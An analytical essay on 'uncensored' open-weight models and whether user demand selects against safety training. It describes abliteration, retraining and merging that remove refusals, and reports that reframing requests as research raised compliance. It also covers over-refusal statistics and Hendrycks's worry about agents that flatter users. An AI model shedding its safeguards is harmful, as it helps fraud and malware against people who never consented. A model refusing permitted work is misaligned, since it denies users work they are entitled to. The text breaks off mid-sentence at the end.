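# Uncensored open-weight models and whether user demand selects against safety training

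## Open-weight models, refusals and the meaning of selection

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released such models, usually after training them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making explosives. Hobbyists and small companies then publish altered copies that refuse far less, often with the word "uncensored" in the name. If people keep choosing the altered copies, refusal might become rarer among the models in use, much as a trait becomes less common when the animals that carry it have few offspring. How far that comparison with natural selection holds depends on what people copy and why.

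### What an open-weight release hands over

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers (billions of them in most current models) that set how strongly each node in a neural network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. An open-weight release gives away the trained weights as a file. It usually leaves out the training data and code, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source".

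People can use a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, only through an interface that the developer controls. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it for what. A developer can do none of this to a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's disk. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, can take a copy down, and Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual users, but anyone who saved the file can upload it elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make people switch to it.

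Besides the model, a company's chat service may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave the filter out. Any restraint must then come from the model's parameters, which anyone can change.

The same openness also has benefits. People can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Researchers can study its internal workings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure. It also says they are only several months behind the best closed models, so the models at issue here are quite capable.

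### Where refusals come from

Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, over weeks or months. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding outputs that people rate highly and penalising those that people rate badly. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), large numbers of workers teach the big companies' models when and how to refuse.

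So a model's knowledge and its refusals have largely separate origins. A model that declines to explain something may well hold the explanation, and a person who removes the refusal gets access to what pre-training put there. (If the developer kept the dangerous material out of the pre-training data, removing refusals does not bring it back.)

How often a model refuses depends on how someone phrases the request. The article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. When the testers kept the technical content of a request and changed only the stated reason, from an openly harmful purpose to research, the compliance rate rose from 17 to 42 percent.

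Models can also over-refuse, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a Python program, which could be misread as a question about killing a snake. According to the paper, training a model to reject more harmful prompts may also make it reject more harmless ones that look like them. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise treats over-refusal as a side effect of stronger safety training, common enough that researchers have built test sets for it, including XSTest and OR-Bench.

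Downloads of an uncensored model are hard to interpret as evidence of what users want, because a programmer tired of silly refusals and a person seeking weapon instructions may download the same file.

### Uncensored models and repackaged copies

Here, an uncensored model is any altered copy of a model in which someone has deliberately reduced refusals, by any method. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that tricks an intact model into answering, for instance by posing a forbidden question as a poem. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so the next person to open the model still gets refusals, and a company that runs the model as a service may patch the weakness. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes the two by permanence, since the maker of an uncensored model permanently changes the parameters and everyone who copies the file receives the change. This is the difference that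 matters for selection, because a clever prompt can circulate too, but later copies of the model don't inherit it.

People arrive at an uncensored model by three routes:

- Retraining continues a model's training on material that teaches it to comply.
- Direct editing, which its practitioners call abliteration, changes the parameters involved in refusing without retraining the model.
- Merging blends the parameters of a model that is already uncensored with those of another model.

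None of these guarantees a model that never refuses. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones, and counted partial as well as full compliance. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent, so "uncensored" is a matter of degree. These models belong to a wider class called derivatives, which includes every model made from another by retraining, editing, merging or compression. Many derivatives have nothing to do with refusals.

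Compression determines who can run a model. Developers commonly publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters fills about 16 gigabytes, more than the graphics memory of many home computers. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the same model to roughly 4 gigabytes and makes it less accurate, though usually not enough to spoil it for everyday use. File formats such as GGUF also let a program use a computer's ordinary memory when graphics memory is too small, at lower speed. A repackaged copy is a model that someone has compressed or converted in this way. Even at 4 bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, would fill some 1,400 gigabytes. Most uncensored models are much smaller. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection of 8,608 entries on Hugging Face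 was about 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the entries used GGUF.

The people who uncensor models and the people who repackage them are mostly different people. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 entries for directly uncensored models and 8,164 for repackaged copies of such models, or about 2.4 copies each. The entries came from at least 1,055 producers (accounts that make uncensored models) and at least 1,011 redistributors (accounts that repackage models made by others), and only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed. 10a Labs argues that a model is not practically available at scale to application developers until someone has compressed and mirrored it. Many of these developers get their models through Ollama, a popular program and library for running models locally.

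Redistributors don't remove refusals from the models they compress. They pass on whichever version they started with, whether that is the developer's original release with its safety training or an uncensored model that complies with requests.

### Lewontin's conditions on a sharing site

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) named three principles that evolution by natural selection requires. Individuals in a population differ (variation), they survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal copying, in the terms of this subject), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this summary perhaps the most commonly cited. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later wording of Lewontin's, in which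 inheritance means only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait. If all three principles hold for a trait, we should expect its frequency to change.

Lewontin stressed that the principles involve little biology. They do not depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, downloading a model does not use it up, so the number of refusing models in use could rise every year while their share fell.

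Variation is easy to establish, since sharing sites often host an original model alongside versions that refuse much less. Inheritance is, if anything, stronger than in animals, because a copied file is identical to the original and a repackaged one is nearly so. Hendrycks (2023) applied Lewontin's conditions to AI in general in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and he regards the inheritance condition as plainly met because people make new systems by copying or modifying old ones.

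People copy some uncensored models more than others. Other accounts made about 1,800 repackaged copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine per model, compared with an average of 2.4. But this only compares uncensored models with one another. For refusal to lose ground, people would have to copy uncensored models at a higher rate than originals, and we can't tell whether they do because 10a Labs collected data only on uncensored models.

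Selection on Hugging Face looks more like dog breeding than like what mainly worries Hendrycks, which is future AI agents that might act to secure their own survival. The models people copy are files of parameters that do nothing to spread themselves, though the word "selection" can suggest otherwise. A producer picks an original to alter, a redistributor picks models to repackage, someone with a laptop picks one file from a long list, and a programmer picks the default for an application. Each may have reasons unconnected with refusal, such as size, speed or skill in a particular language. Of two of the largest redistributors in the 10a Labs data, one chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The other has converted more than 26,000 models and also adds to the count of uncensored copies, but it did not choose models for that trait.

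A trait can also become rarer without anyone preferring to copy its rivals. Suppose that 90 of every 100 model copies in use refuse harmful requests and 10 do not (the numbers are invented). If each refusing copy gives rise to two copies in the next round and each uncensored copy to four, the refusing share falls from 90 to about 82 percent. This is selection: the trait changes in frequency because people copy its carriers more or less often than others. Now suppose instead that every copy gives rise to two, so that nobody favours either kind, but somebody uncensors one in ten of the new copies of refusing models. The refusing share falls to 81 percent. This is a transmission change: the copies differ from what people copied them from. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory that, as Hendrycks points out, makes no reference to genetics, separates the two:

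$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait (1 for a copy that refuses, 0 for one that does not), $w$ is the number of copies made from each copy, $\Delta z$ is the average difference between a copy and its descendants, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance term is selection and the other term is transmission change. In the invented example, the numerator of the selection term is −0.18 in the selection case, the numerator of the transmission term is −0.18 in the transmission case, and the other term is zero each time. Someone who only counted models before and after could hardly tell the two cases apart.

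Real counts are even harder to interpret. Uncensoring a model is a transmission change, though a producer may well do it because users have asked for it, and selection could enter through what users then download. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine each day may add to the total each day, as Sokhansanj warns. Once a file is on a private computer, nobody outside can tell whether its owner uses it daily or has forgotten it.

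Developers do not ordinarily build their next release from the most popular uncensored copy of the last one. They have their own data, methods and earlier models to start from. Refusal could therefore become rare among the copies that hobbyists run but stay common in new releases, unless those copies somehow influence what developers do. Hendrycks defines inheritance broadly enough to include such influence, since he requires only that each generation learn from earlier ones or be affected by them in any way. A developer who noticed the demand and relaxed the next model's safety training would fit the definition, and so would one who trained on text from uncensored models. Whether user demand selects against safety training therefore depends on whether people's choices make refusal rarer among the models in use and, if they do, whether that change would reach the models that developers release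 next.

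## Why people want models that do not refuse

In May 2023 Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, wrote the essay *Uncensored Models* to defend the altered chat models he was publishing on Hugging Face. People who make such models today give much the same reasons. Several of these are reasons for running a model on one's own computer, which people could also do with an unaltered model.

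### Hartford's four arguments

Hartford grants that a popular chatbot on a public website should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine, and that refusals protect the company behind it from legal and political trouble. His first objection is to the source of the refusals in open-weight models. The open-weight chat models of the time, such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, were trained on ChatGPT's answers, so they learned to refuse what OpenAI had taught ChatGPT to refuse, even though OpenAI did not build them. Nobody outside the company knew the reasons for its choices, and Hartford thought the result reflected American popular culture and law and leaned liberal.

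His first objection is that no single alignment is the correct one, where "alignment" is his word for a model's refusals together with its political slant. He writes that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and that even if one alignment were correct, it need not be OpenAI's. He adds that refusals obstruct lawful uses, since novelists need villains who torture and murder, and wondering how a bomb works is very different from building one.

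Hartford's third argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He says his toaster toasts when he wants it to, and he sees no reason why a model on his own machine should decide whether to answer him.

The fourth is about design. Hartford wants "composable alignment", in which developers start from a model that follows instructions without restrictions, and whoever deploys it adds restrictions that suit the audience. He says in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* that he does not oppose alignment but thinks service providers should handle it, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each set their own rules for the model they run.

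The argument from ownership gives control to the user, while the argument from design gives it to whoever deploys the model. When a company runs a model for its customers, composable alignment lets the company decide what the model refuses, so customers may still get objections to their requests. Someone who runs a model at home is both deployer and user, so nobody else is there to add a restriction.

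A deployer may also add no restrictions. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. An AI classifier sorted the projects and no human checked the results, so the share is rough. The developers of these projects are deployers in Hartford's sense, and his scheme leaves the choice of restrictions to them.

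Hartford's composability argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A Catholic charity can add its own rules to a model that already refuses to help with bombs, and it would be unlikely to want to remove that refusal. It needs to start from an unrestricted model only where the developer's refusals block something it wants to do.

### From WizardLM-Uncensored to Dolphin

WizardLM was a chat model built on LLaMA, Meta's first family of open-weight models. Hartford retrained LLaMA on WizardLM's training examples after removing refusals and answers he considered biased. He published WizardLM-Uncensored in sizes of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, along with a similar version of a related model, Wizard-Vicuna. Deciding which answers are biased requires political judgement, and a reader commenting on the essay asked whether Hartford was simply giving the model a different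 bias. The question is awkward for Hartford because he denies that there is one correct alignment.

Hartford's next project, Dolphin, began as an open reproduction of Orca, a Microsoft model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing through a grant, which gave it no stake in any future company. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project and could only decide whether he should thank it in public.

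Cognitive Computations came to present Dolphin as a general-purpose model. Its *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* describes a model for local use that is good for coding, mathematics and agentic work (tasks in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools). It credits Hartford, Ben Gitter and BlouseJury, and thanks several computing companies for lending hardware or services. Venice.ai, which sells access to models, later commissioned its own Dolphin model.

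A later description, AlphaNeural's *Dolphin X1 8B*, addresses businesses that build products on the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It lists four complaints about the companies behind those models: they control the standing instructions, change or withdraw versions without warning, impose one alignment on every application, and can see every query. Only the complaint about alignment concerns refusals. A business that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, with the safety training intact, would already control the instructions, the version and the data.

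Cognitive Computations has since become Quixi AI, and Dolphin has moved to a separate Hugging Face account. The group's stated values include curiosity, freedom and "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a reference to the American constitutional right to bear arms. In a May 2026 post about a programming language he was designing, Hartford still introduced himself as Dolphin's creator. By then Dolphin models powered 30 percent of the GitHub projects in the 10a Labs data.

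Hartford has consistently placed responsibility on the people who use and host uncensored models. He ended his 2023 essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter. He told 404 Media that the information was already in the base model, that he was merely separating the alignment from it, and that whoever hosts a service should choose its restrictions. This view seems to leave the maker of the altered model responsible for very little. 10a Labs describes a GitHub user who built two hacking tools on a version of Dolphin and advertised one as a malware generator. By Hartford's reasoning, only that user and anyone who used the tools would be to blame.

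### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers have measured over-refusal better than any other complaint. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early work. XSTest demonstrated the problem with 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts and 32 models, and found that safer models tended to over-refuse more.

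Some older open-weight models often refused to judge whether a text was offensive. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which covers simple labelling tasks, reports that when the prompt did not require an answer, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) refused the offensiveness task 74 percent of the time, Llama 3 (8 billion) 55 percent and Gemma 2 (9 billion) 40 percent. A moderator who wanted to use one of these models to sort abusive comments had an ordinary reason to look for an uncensored copy.

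Refusal of harmless prompts has become a weaker reason to want these models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 7,664 prompts from ten public test collections and found the classic over-refusal collections close to saturated. Presumably the models now answer nearly all of those harmless prompts, so the tests can no longer distinguish between the models. However, Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that many ordinary users still find the safeguards on leading models too sensitive.

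Models still refuse legitimate requests in fields where experts and attackers use the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Every request was legitimate, but models refused 12.2 percent of them. They refused 30.5 percent of prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 percent of prompts that meant the same without those terms. Stating that the work was authorised did not help. Of the three models tested, one built with an emphasis on safety refused 19.5 percent of requests, a leading general model 10.2 percent and an open-source model 6.6 percent. A defender using the safety-focused model could therefore have avoided most refusals by switching to the open-source model, without modifying it.

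*RefusalBench* measures how often models refuse biology requests. It combines each of 47 protein-design tasks with three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Nineteen models received all 141 prompts five times each, and three other models classified the answers. Outright refusals ranged from 0.1 percent of answers for one model to 94.6 percent for another.

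A model might be right to refuse some of the riskier prompts, so these figures are not error rates. Weidener and colleagues therefore also measured how well each model distinguished risky prompts from harmless ones, using Youden's J, which is the share of risky cases a test catches minus the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Grok 4.20 did best, at 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Refusing more often did not necessarily make a model better at identifying risky prompts.

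In the study, models reached through Anthropic's service had odds of refusing about 21 times as high as the others, and 99.8 percent of Anthropic's outright refusals carried the same policy code. The authors take this as a sign that the refusals arise somewhere in Anthropic's service and not in the model's weights. They work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and say they have met such refusals in their routine work, so they have a stake in the question. But if they are right, a biologist can avoid these refusals by switching to an open-weight model, without altering it.

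Better refusals would be another remedy. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad topic bans restrict legitimate defenders. It proposes that developers judge a request by its technical substance, including how much it would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defence and how often legitimate users need it. This is a good answer to over-refusal in principle, though it does little for users today, who cannot make a developer recalibrate a model but can download a copy that someone else has stripped of its refusals.

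### Fiction, privacy, security testing and politics

Hartford's argument from lawful use is easiest to accept for fiction. Erotic role-play between an adult and a program on that adult's computer need not affect anyone else, and calibrating refusals better will not help if a developer has decided not to offer it. 10a Labs counted 76 role-play projects and 16 storytelling projects devoted to sexual content on GitHub, mostly small personal efforts. These counts probably understate the interest, because general-purpose uncensored chatbots made up 37 percent of all the projects and people can use those for fiction too. But the same model will also write sexual material about a real person who has not consented.

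Privacy is a weaker reason than it seems for choosing an uncensored model, because any model run at home, with or without its safety training, keeps the user's questions from its developer. Privacy also hides misuse. Observers know of one claimed case only because the person mentioned it in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the person claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building.

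Security testers want models that do not refuse because they have to carry out something close to an attack to check whether a system withstands it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, added that police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot.

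Companies have begun to sell to this market. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder of the company wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do. Some security firms value such services, while others prefer to retrain existing models themselves. Abliteration.ai lets customers add their own restrictions, much as Hartford proposed. But it had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it could help attackers as well as defenders.

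Chinese political censorship is the best example for the argument from pluralism. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Pan and Xu which found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese far more often than models from elsewhere. Few people outside the Chinese government would defend those refusals as safety measures. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that Perplexity had retrained to answer such questions. But someone could object to a government's censorship and still want models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

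Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, and his aims are openly political. He told NPR that a very small set of entities now decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate in which he does not want to work. His larger worry is that existing power structures will become permanent if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models. He is therefore working to keep Heretic available even if Hugging Face takes abliterated models down.

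Weidmann's argument is stronger than Hartford's toaster argument because it doesn't depend on misuse being rare. Someone could accept that uncensored models will help some criminals and still prefer that to a world in which only the powerful have them. Its strength depends on how much of the imbalance in power comes from refusals. The developers of the most capable closed models keep the weights to themselves, and removing refusals from a less capable open-weight model does not change that. An open-weight release already gives ordinary users a good deal of power, even with its refusals in place.

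### Who bears the harm

Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut his essay and then to answer the rebuttal. He posted both as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, with a note that his own argument was stronger "and, of course, correct". One objection in the rebuttal is that his toaster analogy is flawed because AI can affect a whole society. Another is that the interest group that wants its own model might be a hate group. The answer to the rebuttal is that law enforcement should deal with extremists, and that societies punish dangerous drivers without banning cars.

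A toaster is a poor comparison mainly because misusing one mostly harms its owner. When someone uses a model to defraud a pensioner or write malware, the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, and "it's my computer" does not address that harm. A car is a better comparison, but it supports Hartford less than the exchange suggests. Governments license drivers, set safety standards for vehicles and require number plates so that the police can find whoever caused a crash. A model file on a private disk has no comparable controls, and punishing misuse afterwards works only if someone can trace it.

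SC Media reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, likens abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed, to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. The comparison captures the models' lack of reluctance, but it is loose because a sociopath has his own aims, while these models act only when someone asks them to.

Hunter is more worried by how some of these models talk to users than by the information they provide. He described to NPR a "bubbly persona" that praises the user's idea of building a bomb, and he fears what such encouragement might do to someone with no other social connection. Search engines don't praise a user's plans, which is a difference from AI that Weidmann's view of it as a similar information tool leaves out. Hunter was describing demonstrations, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary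 use.

Anthropic has warned more generally that states and other groups would probably use models like GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to cause real-world harm. It reached this conclusion after its researchers used abliteration and other techniques on GLM-5.3 and the altered model failed every refusal test they ran, according to Wright. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. That is a reason to want independent tests, but it does not make the prediction implausible.

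### Whether the information is available anyway

Defenders of uncensored models often reply that refusals protect nobody because anyone can find the same information elsewhere. Hartford, for example, has remarked that it is already in the base model. Others point to the web, to models with intact safety training that answer a refused request once someone rewords it, and to the thousands of uncensored copies already in circulation.

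Each of these arguments has some merit. Unaltered models do provide meaningful help with preparing terrorism despite their guardrails, according to the article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. But in Sokhansanj's test, described earlier, altered models complied with unsafe prompts about four times as often as unaltered ones. The argument that uncensored copies already exist also holds only for models of similar ability. Another uncensored version of an old 8-billion-parameter model changes almost nothing, but the first uncensored version of a much more capable model makes new capabilities available.

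Models can also provide more than information. A web page can explain how a class of malware works, but it cannot write a version for a particular target, find out why it failed and try again. As models get better at this work, web search becomes a weaker substitute for them. To measure how much help an uncensored model adds, researchers would need to compare people who attempt the same task with the model and with web search alone. Counting refusals does not measure this difference.

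Defenders of uncensored models also can't easily claim that the models do what no other tool will do for honest users while adding nothing for criminals. If web search gives a criminal everything that an uncensored model would, it presumably gives novelists and security testers much of what they want too, and refusals hinder them little.

A better version of the reply is that refusals mostly burden honest users, because a determined attacker will reword the request, search for longer or hire someone, while an honest user with a deadline gives up at the first refusal. This seems right for skilled and patient attackers, whom a refusal was never likely to stop. It is much less convincing for people who act on impulse or lack the skill to work around a refusal, such as the isolated person Hunter has in mind, because a small obstacle may be enough to stop them.

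## The argument that demand selects against safety training, and the argument against it

Novelists, security testers and fraudsters have different reasons for downloading a model that does not refuse requests, but every download makes another copy of it. In March 2023, two months before Hartford's essay appeared, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that what people choose to copy will shape AI systems, whatever the original designers intended. He was writing mainly about future AI agents, so his argument needs some changes to apply to model files on a sharing site. Two philosophers have replied that AI systems are more like domesticated animals than wild ones. Their reply also applies differently to uncensored models.

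### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Flukes that do this get into their next host, even though they don't plan it.

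Hendrycks argues for the premise about selfishness partly from side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Hendrycks therefore expects it to generally do better, and companies to adopt agents like it. He also doubts that what makes animals and people cooperate, such as kinship and the expectation of returned favours, would protect humans from AIs that no longer needed them.

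The premise about natural selection rests on Lewontin's conditions, which Hendrycks thinks AI development plainly meets. Demand affects one of them, that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks calls the degree to which a system spreads its "fitness" and compares it with a product's success. When a product sells well, its supplier keeps improving it and competitors imitate it. Being useful raises a system's fitness, but so does merely seeming useful, so he worries about systems that tell people what they want to hear. He regards it as settled that selection will occur, but not how strong it will be. He thinks it will be stronger if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones and if competition is intense.

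Hendrycks argues that competition limits developers' choices, in reply to the objection that they could simply build safe systems. A developer under pressure from rivals mostly picks the traits that keep it competitive, and if it holds back for safety, someone else may build a less constrained system and overtake it. He therefore does not separate artificial selection, in which people breed for traits they want, from natural selection, and he counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

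Hendrycks also finds a loss of safety in the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in the 2010s by playing against itself, was more capable and harder to understand. Language models went further in both respects and had abilities their developers had not anticipated. These examples show developers giving up transparency for better performance, but they don't show anyone preferring a program because it was less safe. Hendrycks also recalls that within days of ChatGPT's release, people got it to explain how to build a bomb. This example is closer to the subject of refusals, but it is evidence that ChatGPT's refusals were weak, not that refusals were becoming rarer.

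### Applying the argument to downloaded models

The argument that user demand selects against safety training keeps the structure of Hendrycks's reasoning but changes what the reasoning is about:

- Hendrycks expects AI agents to differ in their goals and abilities. On a sharing site, the relevant difference is in how often variants of a model refuse.
- Hendrycks expects new systems to resemble the ones they come from. A downloaded or repackaged copy refuses about as often as the file someone made it from.
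- Hendrycks expects systems in greater demand to spread further. The application adds a claim about what people demand, namely that they tend to prefer the copy that refuses less.
- Hendrycks concludes that selfish agents will have the most influence. The application concludes only that refusing models will make up a shrinking share of the models in use.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about what people prefer, and the best reason to believe that claim is the point about side-constraints. A refusal is a side-constraint on a model. If removing it did no other damage, the uncensored copy could do everything the original does and also answer the requests that the original declines, so a user who chose it would lose nothing and might gain something.

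However, losing nothing is not much of a motive. Someone who uses a model to summarise meetings may never see a refusal, and will probably take whichever version is easiest to find, which is often the developer's own. Selection against refusal is strong only if refusals often get in the way of what people want to do. It should therefore be weak among office workers and strong among people who write erotica or test security systems. It should also weaken as developers get rid of refusals that serve no purpose. (If the alteration makes a model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, selection among office workers would even favour the original.)

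Hendrycks's point about competition applies to only some of these people. No rival will put a hobbyist out of business for using a model that refuses, so a hobbyist's choice reflects what they want. A small company selling a companionship app is more like the developers Hendrycks has in mind. If its customers leave for an app that refuses less, it may switch to an uncensored model even though its founders would rather not.

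Calling an uncensored model "selfish" is misleading, because it is more obedient to its user than the original, which is nearly the opposite of what people ordinarily mean by selfishness. It can still be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, because if it spreads by being useful to fraudsters, its spread harms their victims. But Hendrycks himself says that selfishness in this sense does not entail self-preservation or power-seeking, so it doesn't imply that the model would resist deletion or seek power. He also counts car designs among the things that evolve, and he does not claim that everything that evolves endangers humanity. A chat model on a laptop is closer to a car design than to the autonomous agents he fears, though less so when its owner lets it act through other software.

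The application is more modest than Hendrycks's argument and easier to defend. It requires only that people copy uncensored models more often than comparable originals because the uncensored models refuse less. It doesn't depend on a prediction about superhuman agents.

### AI systems as domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. In their view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems undergo selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but then predicts selfishness, which we should expect from blind selection, where no intelligent agent decides which variants reproduce.

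Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or keep those dogs from breeding. This selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces unselfish animals. Boudry and Friederich use the most common biological test for domestication, which is whether humans control reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, while AI systems are fully domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and discontinue.

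Boudry and Friederich treat domestication as a matter of degree. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which a process can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection along several dimensions. One dimension is how accurately copies reproduce their originals. Another is whether traits pass only from parent to offspring or also spread between unrelated lineages. Companies borrow freely from competitors, and Boudry and Friederich expect this to be especially common where models are open. Merging is a clear example, because it can combine models with quite different histories, which few animal breeders could do. But they consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process.

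By Boudry and Friederich's test, models on Hugging Face are domesticated too, since people do all the copying. This is a good reason not to expect these models to develop a drive for self-preservation, but they can still lose their refusals, because breeders select for what they want and some of the breeders here want models that don't refuse. Boudry and Friederich quote, as a scenario of domestication, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's prediction that a learned system that "didn't do what we want" would soon die out. But a model that refuses a user's request also fails to do what that user wants.

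They would probably not dispute this. They write that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe", and cite fighting dogs and weapons systems that a military selects for deadliness. Their argument therefore contradicts Hendrycks's conclusion about selfish AI, but not the narrower claim that user demand selects against refusal. If anything, it supports that claim, since it treats people's preferences as the main influence on which traits survive.

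Boudry and Friederich find more reassuring evidence in aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, in part because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich use cases like this to show that competition need not erode safety if consumer preferences, regulation or liability give companies a reason to maintain it.

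The pressures that made aviation safer are mostly absent for uncensored models. Airline passengers want safe planes because their own lives are at risk. Someone who uses a model to write phishing emails is in no danger from them, and the recipients have no say in which model the sender uses. Thousands of entries come from accounts that give models away, often with no company behind them, so there is usually no equivalent of an airline to sue. These pressures apply much more to the developers who release the original models, because they have reputations, business customers and regulators to worry about.

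*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a later essay by Boudry, describes the pressure on AI systems from companies, regulators and consumers as pressure to be obedient, helpful and cooperative, even to the point of annoying caution. A developer's product usually combines obedience and caution, because the developer wants a model that helps customers without embarrassing the company. But a user choosing a model may want more obedience and less caution, and an uncensored model provides both.

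### Many breeders and one shared preference

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think domestication is the wrong comparison, because no single person controls which models spread. Their *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. The three researchers accuse Boudry and Friederich of assuming centralised control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they say the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying and modifying open weights is cheap, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which models spread.

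Boudry answers that having many breeders is normal. Nobody ran a central programme for medieval crops or most dog breeds. Thousands of people made separate choices, often without thinking of them as breeding. He adds that varied preferences should make AI systems less likely to all converge on one type, just as dogs have become very different from one another.

I̶f̶ preferences vary in every respect, this is right.

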